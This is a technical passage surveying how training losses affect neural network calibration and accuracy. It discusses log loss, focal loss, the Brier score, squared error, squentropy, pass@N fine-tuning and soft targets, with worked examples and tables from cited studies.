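Neural networks are not always overconfident. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found small networks well calibrated in 2005. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, report that the newest networks are often well calibrated without any later correction. They cite Minderer and colleagues (2021) for image classifiers, and Desai and Durrett (2020) and OpenAI (2023) for language models. They suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. The older image classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly. Many large language models see each example only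 about once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new data, and overconfidence raises both.

### Overconfidence with the right model and plenty of data

Bai and colleagues show that a model can also be overconfident without memorising anything. They study logistic regression with no penalty on the weights, in conditions that look ideal for it. The inputs have d independent Gaussian features, the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*, and there are many more examples (n) than features.

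Their theorem describes what happens when n and d both become large while the ratio d/n stays fixed at some small value. For any prediction p between 0.5 and 1, the true frequency of +1 among the inputs that receive this prediction is less than p, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The overconfidence therefore shrinks as data accumulate, but it is present at every level of confidence.

The cause is estimation error. The true weights minimise the expected loss, but the fitted weights ŵ point in a slightly different direction and are also too long. If θ is the angle between the two and s is the fitted score at an input, then the true log-odds there have an average of

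s cos θ |w*|/|ŵ|

and vary around this average with a standard deviation of |w*| sin θ. For 100 features, 2,000 examples and true weights of length 1, a first-order approximation gives a fitted length of about 1.16 and a cosine of about 0.91. A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.2. The true log-odds at such inputs average only 1.7, and the label is +1 about 84% of the time. With 10,000 examples instead of 2,000, the gap at 0.9 is only a little over 0.01.

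Textbook theory does not predict this bias, because it keeps the number of features fixed while the sample grows. The calibration error is then of order 1/√n and about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues argue that it is more realistic to let the number of features grow with the sample size. In their simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the calibration curves closely match their theory. They also ran logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident both on the true labels and on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model.

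The direction of the bias depends on the curve that converts scores into probabilities, which Bai and colleagues call the activation. They prove that overconfidence occurs at every level if the curve is concave for all positive scores, as the logistic curve is. To show that the bias can be reversed, they construct an activation very close to

1/2 + (z - sin z)/(4π)

for scores z between -2π and 2π, with probabilities of 0 and 1 beyond those limits. This curve is flat at zero and gets steeper as the score moves away, so it is convex for small positive scores. With this activation and its matching loss, the fitted model is underconfident, but in the simulations only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. An increasing curve that levels off at 1 has to be concave somewhere, so no activation of this kind can make a model underconfident at every level.

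The theorem covers logistic regression without regularisation, and Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on the weights will usually reduce the error. With 100 examples per feature, the effect is much too small to explain an ECE of 16.5%. The theorem shows that some overconfidence can remain after memorisation is ruled out, but not how much of a large network's overconfidence arises this way.

### When a proper loss does give calibration

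Błasiok and colleagues ask what a model trained with a proper loss must achieve, short of learning η exactly, to be calibrated. They start from the fact that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its predictions can lower its expected loss.

We can see why by grouping the inputs by the model's prediction. If the label is +1 for 70% of the inputs that get the prediction 0.7, then properness means that replacing 0.7 with any other number cannot lower the expected loss. If the model predicts 0.99 for a group in which only 70% of labels are +1, replacing 0.99 with 0.7 lowers the expected loss. Having each prediction match the fraction of +1 labels in its group is a much weaker condition than accuracy, and even the model that labeled every picture a cat with confidence 0.7 satisfies it.

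Neural networks cannot easily compute functions with arbitrary jumps, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle corrections. A gentle correction changes a prediction q to q + h(q), where h changes no faster than q does. The post-processing gap G is the largest amount by which such a correction can lower the expected Brier score. They compare it with the smooth calibration error S, which is the largest possible average of (y - q)h(q), with y coded as 0 or 1 and h also limited to values between -1 and 1. S is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model, and it does not depend on a choice of bins as the ECE does. The result is

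S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

For a model that always predicts 0.99 when η is 0.7, S is 0.29 and G is 0.29² = 0.084, which is also the model's regret under the Brier score. A similar theorem holds for log loss, but the corrections apply to the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

Temperature scaling is one such correction. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet it lowered the test log loss from 1.50 to 1.04, so that network was far from satisfying the condition on new data, even though it fitted its training data almost perfectly. The logistic regression that Bai and colleagues study fails in the same way. Shrinking all of its scores would lower the expected loss on new examples, but the fitted weights already minimise the loss on the training examples, so further training would not shrink the scores.

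Unlimited data do not solve the problem if the model class is too narrow. In an example by Błasiok and colleagues, half of the inputs have label 0 and are spread evenly between -3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between -1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below -1, one half between -1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The best logistic regression has a slope of about 1.45, so it predicts 0.81 just below x = 1, where the true probability is one half, and 0.90 at x = 1.5, where the label is always 1. Logistic regression can also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss. No logistic regression on x can match the true probabilities, because that would require predicting 0.5 throughout the middle interval and 0 or 1 outside it.

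A deep network can learn such corrections by using an extra layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this is enough for calibration under an idealised form of training. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest expected squared error plus λ times its complexity, and a gentle correction adds at most one unit of complexity. Then S is at most √λ (0.1 when λ = 0.01), because otherwise a correction would lower the error by more than the complexity penalty it adds. They also suggest that people who build leading networks would add a layer if it lowered the test loss much, and that gradient descent may find simple corrections by itself. Both suggestions are plausible but unproven.

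### Focal loss

A different response to overconfidence is to change the loss so that it has less to gain from confident examples. Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017, and Mukhoti and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to calibrate neural networks. If q is the probability the model gives to the correct class, the loss is

-(1 - q)^γ ln q,

which is log loss when γ = 0. With γ = 2, an example with q = 0.9 changes the score about 35 times more slowly than under log loss. In the one-example model of training, the confidence is 0.95 at t = 1,000, instead of 0.999. The slope never reaches zero, so focal loss delays the growth of scores without stopping it. Label smoothing and squared error on the raw score, in contrast, both give the score a finite optimum.

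The cost is that focal loss is not proper. Setting the derivative of its expected value to zero for two classes and γ = 2 gives these best predictions:

| True probability | Best prediction under log loss | Best prediction under focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The more probable class still gets the higher predicted probability, so this distortion need not cause classification errors. But a network that minimised the expected focal loss would be badly underconfident. Focal loss can improve calibration only when this bias towards underconfidence roughly cancels the overconfidence that comes from fitting the training set. The best value of γ therefore depends on the network, the amount of data and the length of training, and with enough data it is zero. Someone who knows γ can convert the loss-minimising prediction back to the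 true probability, but this assumes that training has reached the optimum, which temperature scaling on held-out data does not require.

Focal loss also gives relatively more influence to mislabelled examples. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the score is nine times as large for an example with q = 0.1 as for one with q = 0.9. Under focal loss with γ = 2, it is about 380 times as large.

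### One attempt or many

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of a particular task, usually with log loss. People often judge the result by whether its final answers are correct. If a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs or code that has tests, they can also let the model try many times and keep any attempt that passes. The pass@N score is the share of problems for which at least one of N independent attempts is correct.

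Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found that longer training on log loss can raise a model's success rate when it gets one attempt at a problem but lower it when it gets many. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection of competition mathematics. They trained it to answer without writing out its reasoning, then tested it on 500 other problems.

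| Epochs of training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Over the four epochs, the model gave steadily higher probability to the answer it reached by always picking the most likely next token. Many of these confident answers were wrong, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer mostly repeats it when it answers again. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-70B, a larger model in the same family.

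Chen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Another model has a 0.1 probability of solving each problem on any attempt. The first model solves 50% of the problems however many attempts it makes. The second solves 10% on average with one attempt and more than 50% with seven, and its average approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

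Minimising log loss is not quite equivalent to maximising success on one attempt, although they describe it that way. A model that gives zero probability to a correct answer has an infinite log loss, so log loss strongly favours the second model in this example. The decline in the table looks more like the usual overfitting. The model can keep lowering its loss on the training problems by becoming more certain, and that certainty carries over to new problems, where it is often misplaced.

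Their remedy is to train on the loss

-ln(1 - (1 - p)^N),

where p is the model's probability for the correct answer and the expression inside the logarithm is the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. For N = 1 this is log loss. For larger N its gradient is the gradient of log loss multiplied by a factor that falls towards zero once p is well above 1/N. With N = 256, the factor is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and less than 0.0001 at p = 0.05. Training therefore stops pushing on a problem as soon as the model is likely to solve it in 256 attempts.

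A model trained this way with N = 256 was much less confident after four epochs. Training with an N close to the number of attempts allowed at test time gave the best results, so models trained with a large N did worse when they had few attempts.

The gain was smaller when the model learned to write out its reasoning. After five epochs, log loss gave 9.9% accuracy on one attempt and 60.9% on 64 attempts, while an approximate version of the new loss with N = 64 gave 7.8% and 64.3%. In formal theorem proving, a version that limits confidence at each step raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4% to 39.5% at best. Five models trained with different limits together reached 43.6%, while a single log-loss model given the same total number of attempts reached 39.5%. These gains are useful only where something can pick out the correct attempt, and a person who asks a question only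 once gets a less accurate model than log loss would give.

### Log loss against a loss closer to accuracy

If only one attempt counts, the natural target is the probability of the correct answer. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compare fine-tuning on log loss with fine-tuning on 1 - p, where p is the model's probability for each token of the example solution. The second loss is absolute error, which rewards exaggerated confidence. When several tokens could come next, its expected value is lowest if the model puts all its probability on the most likely one.

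The two losses also weight tokens differently. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 - p under log loss and p(1 - p) under the loss 1 - p. For a token with p = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 0.25. For a token with p = 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the gradient is a hundred times larger under log loss. Tokens to which the model gave a very low probability therefore have the largest gradients under log loss, but gradients near zero under 1 - p.

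Which loss is better depends on what the model already knows. Li and colleagues measure this by the average probability the model gives to the training solutions before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical questions, and below 0.1 for puzzles that require reading words drawn in text characters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for some of their models.

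| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | 1 - p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Text-character puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

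The loss 1 - p works better when the model starts out strong, and log loss works better when it starts out weak. In medicine, the two perform similarly. The zero in the last row is due to small gradients. If almost every correct token has a probability near 0.01, the model learns almost nothing from 1 - p.

Most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens, not from the exact shape of the loss. Log loss applied only to tokens with p of at least 0.2 gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an accuracy of 38.2%, slightly better than the loss 1 - p. Example solutions contain many tokens, and a strong model may give some of them low probability because the writer chose unusual wording or made a mistake. Learning to reproduce such tokens does not help the model solve problems. Focal loss would probably do worse here, since it gives improbable tokens even more relative weight than log loss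 does.

An experiment on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with short answers, suggests that the better choice of loss depends on label quality as well as model strength. Two Qwen2.5 models already answered more than 80% of these questions correctly before fine-tuning. With the original labels, log loss still did better. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 95.0% accuracy with log loss and 93.4% with 1 - p. After Li and colleagues added what they describe as small amounts of label noise, the same model reached only 27.0% with log loss but 91.6% with 1 - p. The advantage of 1 - p seems to require a model that already knows the correct answers to some mislabeled questions.

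Comparing models of different sizes on one task gives imperfect evidence that capability matters. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred the 1 - p model's responses 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, 50% for the 7B model and 58% for the 14B model. The learning rate also changed with size, so capability may not explain the whole trend. A theorem by Li and colleagues shows the same reversal, but only for the first instant of training, and it assumes that a weak model gives every token equal probability.

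Wu and colleagues reweight the gradient of each token in a way that Li and colleagues consider essentially equivalent to training on 1 - p. Zhu and colleagues, in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit how far training can move the model from where it was. Li and colleagues say both methods rely on the model's existing predictions. They note that earlier tests of such methods covered only one domain, where the methods' weakness on unfamiliar tasks would not appear.

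The two fine-tuning studies recommend opposite changes to log loss. Chen and colleagues reduce the gradient on answers that already have high probability, while Li and colleagues reduce it on tokens that have low probability. Both can be right because they measure different things. Li and colleagues average their mathematics scores over 16 samples per problem, drawn at temperature 1, to estimate success on one attempt. At that temperature, a model with more concentrated probabilities has an advantage because it picks fewer unlikely tokens, so some of the gain from 1 - p might disappear if both models always chose their most likely token. The same concentration could also hurt the model over hundreds of attempts, as it did for Chen and colleagues' models after four epochs of log loss.

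## Squared error as a classification loss

Under log loss, a larger score for the correct class always lowers the loss, so scores keep growing after a network has fitted its training data. Squared error on the raw score removes this incentive by giving the score a finite target. The Brier score, which is squared error on a probability from a sigmoid (the logistic link) or a softmax (its many-class version), is strictly proper but sets no finite target for the score.

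### A finite target for the raw score

When squared error is applied to the raw score, the loss at margin m is (1 - m)² and its slope is -2(1 - m), which is zero at a margin of 1. In the one-example model of training, the margin after time t is 1 - exp(-2t). It reaches 0.86 at t = 1 and 0.998 at t = 3, and hardly changes after that.

A model trained with squared error can still be overconfident, even though its target scores are finite. If it memorises a single label for each input, the best scores are 1 and -1 instead of 2η - 1, and the link (1 + f)/2 converts these to probabilities of 1 and 0.

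Squared error rises again once the margin exceeds 1, so training pulls such margins back toward 1, which can cause errors on other examples. Suppose a linear model has to separate points at x = 1 and 2, labelled -1, from points at x = 3 and 4, labelled +1. The line with the lowest squared error is f = 0.8x - 2, which puts the boundary at x = 2.5 and classifies all four correctly. Now add a point at x = 20 with the label +1. The old line classifies it correctly, but with a score of 14 and a loss of 169. The new best line is f = 0.072x - 0.232, which moves the boundary to about x = 3.2 and misclassifies the point at x = 3. Under logistic loss, the point at x = 20 would have had almost no influence.

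The loss does not keep a linear score between 0 and 1, so the new line also gives the point at x = 20 an impossible probability of 1.10.

A flexible model can avoid the misclassification by giving every training point a margin of exactly 1, which may be why the penalty does less harm in large networks than in linear models with few features. Muthukumar and co-authors proved in 2021 that in some settings with more parameters than examples, squared error and hinge loss lead to the same classifier.

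### The Brier score and its gradient

If the true label is 1 and the sigmoid gives it probability q, the Brier score is (1 - q)². The derivative of q with respect to the logit is q(1 - q), so the gradient of the Brier score with respect to the logit is -2q(1 - q)². For log loss, the gradient is -(1 - q).

| Probability of the true label | Gradient, Brier score | Gradient, log loss |
|---|---|---|
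| 0.001 | -0.002 | -0.999 |
| 0.01 | -0.020 | -0.99 |
| 0.1 | -0.16 | -0.9 |
| 0.33 | -0.30 | -0.67 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.5 |
| 0.9 | -0.018 | -0.1 |
| 0.99 | -0.0002 | -0.01 |

When the model is confidently wrong and gives the correct class a probability of only q = 0.001, the gradient with respect to the raw score is about 500 times smaller under the Brier score than under log loss. The Brier gradient is largest at q = 1/3 and shrinks toward zero on both sides. As the raw score for the correct class rises, the Brier loss falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve, so it is not convex in the raw score.

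Unlike the Brier score, squared error on the raw score is unbounded, and its slope steepens as the margin becomes more negative. At a margin of -3, its slope is -8, while the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size. A claim that "squared error" is robust to bad labels is therefore ambiguous unless the form is specified.

Scores also keep growing under the Brier score, though more slowly. In the one-example model, confidence reaches 0.79 at t = 10 and 0.98 at t = 1,000, compared with 0.90 and 0.999 under log loss. So the Brier score does not rule out overconfidence either. In image-classification tests, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) found that networks trained on either the Brier score or log loss were overconfident in the high-confidence bins.

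### Bad labels and slow corrections

A single wrong label can add at most 1 to the total Brier score. The four examples from Long and Servedio's proof show how this limit can help. With 10% of the labels flipped, the classifier that minimised exponential loss misclassified two of them, because a very large score at (1, 0) would have produced too much loss on the flipped labels there.

The Brier score penalizes such a large score very little. A coefficient of 44 on the first coordinate gives the three examples near the origin their best score, 2.2, and gives the example at (1, 0) a score of 44. That example's expected Brier score is then 0.10, compared with a minimum of 0.09. Misclassifying any one example would add at least 0.16, so the combination with the lowest expected Brier score classifies all four correctly. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply here because it covers only convex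 losses. Without convexity, however, gradient descent may not find this combination.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists instability under outliers and label errors as a drawback of log loss, but not of the Brier score. This advantage disappears if the model can fit each input separately and has many labels for each, because both losses are then minimized by predicting the observed label frequencies, which include the wrong labels.

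The same small gradient also slows the correction of real mistakes, because the loss is the same whether the label or the prediction is wrong. In the one-example model, raising the probability of the true label from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of time under log loss and about 511 under the Brier score.

The problem gets worse with more classes, because an untrained model gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear model in which each class has a single input vector, orthogonal to the others. For a class with a share π of the data, the time to reach a given probability grows as (ln K)/π under log loss and as K/π under squared error on softmax outputs. By their formulas, with 1,000 classes, reaching a probability of 0.5 takes a time of about 8/π under log loss and 1,020/π under squared error.

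With squared error on raw scores, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on π but not on K. Tsiolis and colleagues caution that this is not a fair comparison with log loss, because the raw scores do not define probabilities. In this noiseless model, the correct class has the highest score as soon as training begins, whichever loss is used, so the result describes only how fast confidence grows. Their ImageNet experiment tested only log loss, so the prediction for squared error rests on the idealised model.

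### Squared error against log loss in neural networks

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) is the most direct test of squared error in modern networks. It applied squared error to the raw scores and compared it with log loss on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. Each task paired a network with a dataset, and Hui and Belkin averaged its results over five runs with different random starting weights.

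They kept the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for log loss, but used a higher learning rate for squared error. They also removed the softmax layer, which seemed to impede training with squared error. This is consistent with Tsiolis and colleagues' later derivation that learning is slow when squared error is combined with softmax. The targets were 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

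Hui and Belkin also had to rescale the loss for problems with many classes. With 1,000 classes, a network that gives every class a score of zero already matches 999 of the 1,000 targets for each example. They therefore raised the target for the correct class from 1 to M and multiplied its squared error by k, with M = 30 and k = 15 on the largest problems. If a class has probability η, the score that minimizes its expected loss is then ηkM/(ηk + 1 - η). This still rises with η, so the most probable class keeps the highest score, but the score is no longer a probability.

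By their count, squared error was at least as accurate as log loss on 22 of the 28 tasks. Some of the results follow, in per cent.

| Task | Network | Measure | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (detecting paraphrases) | LSTM+CNN | accuracy | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| MRPC | BERT | accuracy | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia text) | Transformer-XL | accuracy | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Librispeech (audiobooks) | VGG+BLSTM | word error rate | 9.8 | 10.6 |
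| Librispeech | Transformer | word error rate | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | accuracy | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | accuracy | 74.6 | 77.0 |

The count of 22 overstates the result. It includes at least five ties, and many of the other differences are a few tenths of a point, about the size of the variation between runs. Some pairs of tasks are also two measures of the same trained network, such as its word and character error rates. The gain of 3.8 points on MRPC and the loss of 2.4 points with EfficientNet are both well outside the variation between runs.

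Squared error needed more epochs than log loss on Librispeech and on ImageNet with ResNet-50. When Hui and Belkin stopped it at the number of epochs that suited log loss, its word error rate on Librispeech with the first network was 10.3% instead of 9.8%, still lower than with log loss. They also report that its results varied less between runs than those of log loss on 21 of the 28 tasks.

They conclude that squared error deserves equal standing with log loss. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that log loss has no large general advantage in accuracy. They point out that settings tuned for log loss put squared error at a disadvantage, but the new learning rates and the rescaling partly offset this.

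### Squentropy

Two of the same researchers later combined the two losses. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, add to log loss the average squared score of the wrong classes:

-ln p + (1/(C - 1)) × the sum of f² over the wrong classes,

where p is the softmax probability of the correct class and C is the number of classes. The squared term holds the wrong scores near zero, and log loss pushes the correct score up. The new loss needs no rescaling, and most of the experiments used the settings for log loss unchanged.

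Squentropy had the best or tied-for-best accuracy on 24 of 34 tasks. It had the lowest ECE on 26 of the 32 tasks where Hui and colleagues could compute ECE. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network had the following results.

| Loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Squentropy | 77.5% | 10.9% |
| Log loss | 76.7% | 17.9% |
| Squared error, M = 10 | 76.5% | 12.7% |

Hui and colleagues also trained small networks on 121 mostly small tabular datasets. Squentropy was more accurate than log loss on 94 of them and better calibrated on 83. The accuracy gains are usually small, and the researchers acknowledge that the gain on a single task is often not significant.

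The calibration results for squared error should be interpreted differently because the experiment put its raw scores through a softmax, which the loss does not require. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, squared error had an accuracy of 97.7% but an ECE of 75%. If the correct digit has a score of 1 and the other nine have scores of 0, the softmax gives a confidence of e/(e + 9), or 0.23. The gap between this confidence and the accuracy accounts for almost all of the ECE. On CIFAR-100, raising M to 10 increases the confidence calculated this way from about 0.03 to 0.995. The ECE of squared error in these tests therefore depends mainly on M, and is weak evidence of how well the scores would serve as probabilities under the loss's own link.

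In the fairer comparison, with log loss, squentropy had the lower ECE on 27 of 32 tasks. Hui and colleagues suggest that the squared term acts as a regulariser, restraining the size of the weights. In the three image networks they examined, the last layer's weights had a much smaller norm (overall size) under squentropy throughout training. This fits the account of growing scores, though results from three networks cannot show that the smaller weights caused the better calibration.

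Squentropy is not proper when a softmax supplies the probabilities. With two classes and a true probability of 0.9, the prediction that minimises its expected value is 0.73. With 100 classes, and the remaining probability spread evenly, it is 0.89. So with two classes, some of the improvement in calibration could come from a bias towards underconfidence that offsets overfitting, as with focal loss. With 100 classes, that bias is too small to explain the drop in ECE from 17.9% to 10.9%. Squentropy slows the growth of confidence on a memorised example but does not stop it, because the correct class's score can still grow without limit.

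The 2023 experiments also retested plain squared error, with less favourable results. On Librispeech with the VGG+BLSTM network, its advantage in word error rate shrank from 0.8 points to 0.2. Squared error was less accurate than log loss on all six new tasks, five of them in vision, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. This strengthens the earlier hint that log loss does better on images. The two studies share authors, code and settings, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

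### Training text generators on the Brier score

A language model's training text gives one next token at each position, so the Brier score can replace log loss there too. The Brier score of a whole text is hard to compute directly because it depends on the probability of every other text the model could have produced, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 texts of 20 tokens. Log loss depends only on the probability of the text that occurred, and it is essentially the only proper score with that property.

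*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each next-token prediction separately. A model that predicts every next token with its true probability also gives every text its true probability, so the sum of the token scores is still strictly proper. The Brier score for one token, written as a score to maximise, is 2p - S, where p is the probability of the token that occurred and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. The paper also tests another strictly proper rule, the spherical score, which is p/√S.

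When Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, the models learned fastest and performed best with log loss. The spherical score came second, and the Brier score was slowest and worst. This is probably because log loss gives larger gradients early in training. If a new model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, the gradient on the correct token's score is about 16,000 times smaller under the Brier score than under log loss. Shao and colleagues also suspect this cause, but note that they used settings chosen for log loss.

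The order changed when they trained first on log loss and switched to another score for the last part of training, keeping the total number of steps the same. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which rates overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. For English to German, BLEU rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and to 28.07 with the spherical score. Another published alternative to log loss reached 27.95 in the same set-up, so the gain is not unique to proper scores.

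The gains were larger when they fine-tuned LLaMA models on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses:

| Model and translation | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, English to German | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese to English | 13.17 | 17.75 | 17.95 |
| LLaMA-13B, English to German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| LLaMA-13B, Chinese to English | 16.27 | 19.99 | 19.59 |

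Training on the Brier score added an average of 3.3 points across four translation directions for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. On open-ended questions, the models trained on the Brier and spherical scores did better at extraction and reasoning, while the one trained on log loss did better at writing, role-play and science.

Li and colleagues later found a similar pattern for the loss 1 - p, whose gradient is also tiny when p is small. They also tried a family of losses, (1 - p^α)/α, which approaches log loss as α approaches 0 and equals 1 - p at α = 1. Accuracy on mathematics peaked near α = 1, while accuracy on the text-character puzzles was best at α = 0.1, the smallest value they tried. Their main experiments did not include the Brier score, but its gradient suggests the same rule of thumb, that the model should already give the right tokens a reasonable probability before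 the switch.

As Shao and colleagues fine-tuned translation models on the Brier score, the Brier score on test data and BLEU both improved, but log loss got much worse. When a correct token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, log loss on that token rises by 6.9, while the Brier score barely changes. They produced the translations with beam search, which looks for probable texts and would rarely choose the token at either probability.

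The weak penalty on very small probabilities also interfered with label smoothing, which moves a little target probability from the correct token to all the others. In ten translation tasks with small datasets, models trained with smoothing averaged 33.91 BLEU. Fine-tuning them on the plain Brier score lowered the average to 33.63, and fine-tuning on a smoothed Brier score gave only 33.80. The average rose to 34.49 when Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability fell below the smoothed target, which made the loss steep for the smallest probabilities, as log loss is.

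The supplement to *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) presents the Brier score as an alternative training objective, though the main method uses log loss. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the tokens a model uses to state its confidence, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses it as a reward for forecasts.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses the Brier score to evaluate text generators that cannot output the probability of a token. Two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate, which is the number of samples that match the true token, minus 1 if the samples match each other. Its average is 2p - S, where p is the probability of the true token and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. In tests on ordinary language models at different stages of training, a measure built on this idea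 had a correlation of -0.966 with log loss, negative because higher is better for the measure and lower is better for log loss. But Shao and colleagues saw one measure improve while the other got worse when a model was trained on the Brier score, so the close agreement may not hold for such models.

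## Training and scoring on soft targets

In nearly all the experiments so far, the label was a single class that counted as entirely correct. Many datasets and training methods use soft targets instead, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Log loss and squared error both train a model to output the average of its targets. Whether that output is a probability of being right depends on what the targets measure.

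### Four sources of soft targets

| Source | What a target of 0.7 means |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 70% of annotators chose this class |
| Distillation | another model, called the teacher, gave this class a probability of 0.7 |
| Label smoothing | the developer lowered the target for the labelled class from 1 to 0.7 |
| Partial credit | this answer earns 70% of the marks |

The share of human labels for a class is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks that class. The probability that the class is correct can be very different. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and each annotator independently has a 70% chance of naming the animal correctly. If seven of ten say "cat", the odds of a cat are (0.7/0.3)^(7 - 3), or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. If the annotators all make the same mistakes, the probability could be much lower.

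A teacher's probability is an estimate that is only as good as the teacher's calibration. Label smoothing uses a constant that the developer picks before seeing any particular example. This constant matches a real probability only if the labels happen to be wrong at that rate.

Partial credit is not always a probability. Every examiner may agree that an essay deserves 0.6 of the marks, but that doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of being right. The same question of whether a fractional score is a probability comes up when a grader scores a model's answer against a rubric, or when raters split over which of two answers is better.

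### The average target

For a target t and a reported probability q, log loss is

-t ln q - (1 - t) ln(1 - q).

For a soft target t and a reported probability q of the label +1, the log loss is -t log q - (1 - t) log(1 - q). This equals the expected log loss when the label is +1 with probability t, so the best report is q = t. If the targets vary among inputs that the model cannot tell apart, only their mean matters, because the loss is linear in t. The mean is also the best report under squared error, because the average of (t - q)² is (mean target - q)² plus the variance of the targets, which does not depend on q.

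At a mean target of 0.7, the best raw score is 0.42 for exponential loss, 0.85 for logistic loss and 0.40 for squared error. These are the same as the best scores for hard labels when η = 0.7. Each loss's link function converts its score back to 0.7.

This works only if the target is used to weight the two possible labels. If a soft label goes straight into the margin instead, a target of 0.7 becomes y = 0.4 on the scale from -1 to +1. Squared error, (0.4 - f)², is still lowest at the right score, f = 0.4. But exp(-0.4f) and ln(1 + exp(-0.4f)) keep falling as f grows, so exponential and logistic loss would again have no finite best score.

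Soft targets also change what happens when a network memorises its training data. With η = 0.7 and one hard label per input, memorising drives every probability to 0 or 1. If each input has a target of 0.7, a network that memorises the targets outputs 0.7 for every input. Its log loss is 0.61, the lowest possible for that target, so a training loss far above zero does not necessarily mean a poor fit.

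Absolute error, |t - q|, is lowest on average when the report is the median target rather than the mean. If three indistinguishable answers receive marks of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean is 0.7 but the best report under absolute error is 0.9. With hard labels the median is always 0 or 1, so absolute error rewards exaggeration.

### Linear scores reward certainty

A natural way to score a prediction against a soft target is to measure how much the two overlap:

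tq + (1 - t)(1 - q).

At a target of 0.6, the score for reporting q is 0.4 + 0.2q. An honest report of 0.6 scores 0.52, and a report of 1 scores 0.60. The score is linear in q and increases with q whenever the target is above one half, so the best report is then 1. With several classes, the best report puts all its probability on the class with the highest target.

The overlap is also the average mark a model gets when it samples its answer from its own probabilities. Training the model to maximise this average therefore pushes it towards always giving the same answer, even if the marks are soft.

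Subtracting a penalty for concentrated probabilities fixes this. If the score is twice the overlap minus the sum q² + (1 - q)², which is a form of the Brier score, an honest prediction still scores 0.52, but a fully confident one scores only 0.20. Even with soft targets, a scoring rule needs the right curvature to be proper.

### Label smoothing

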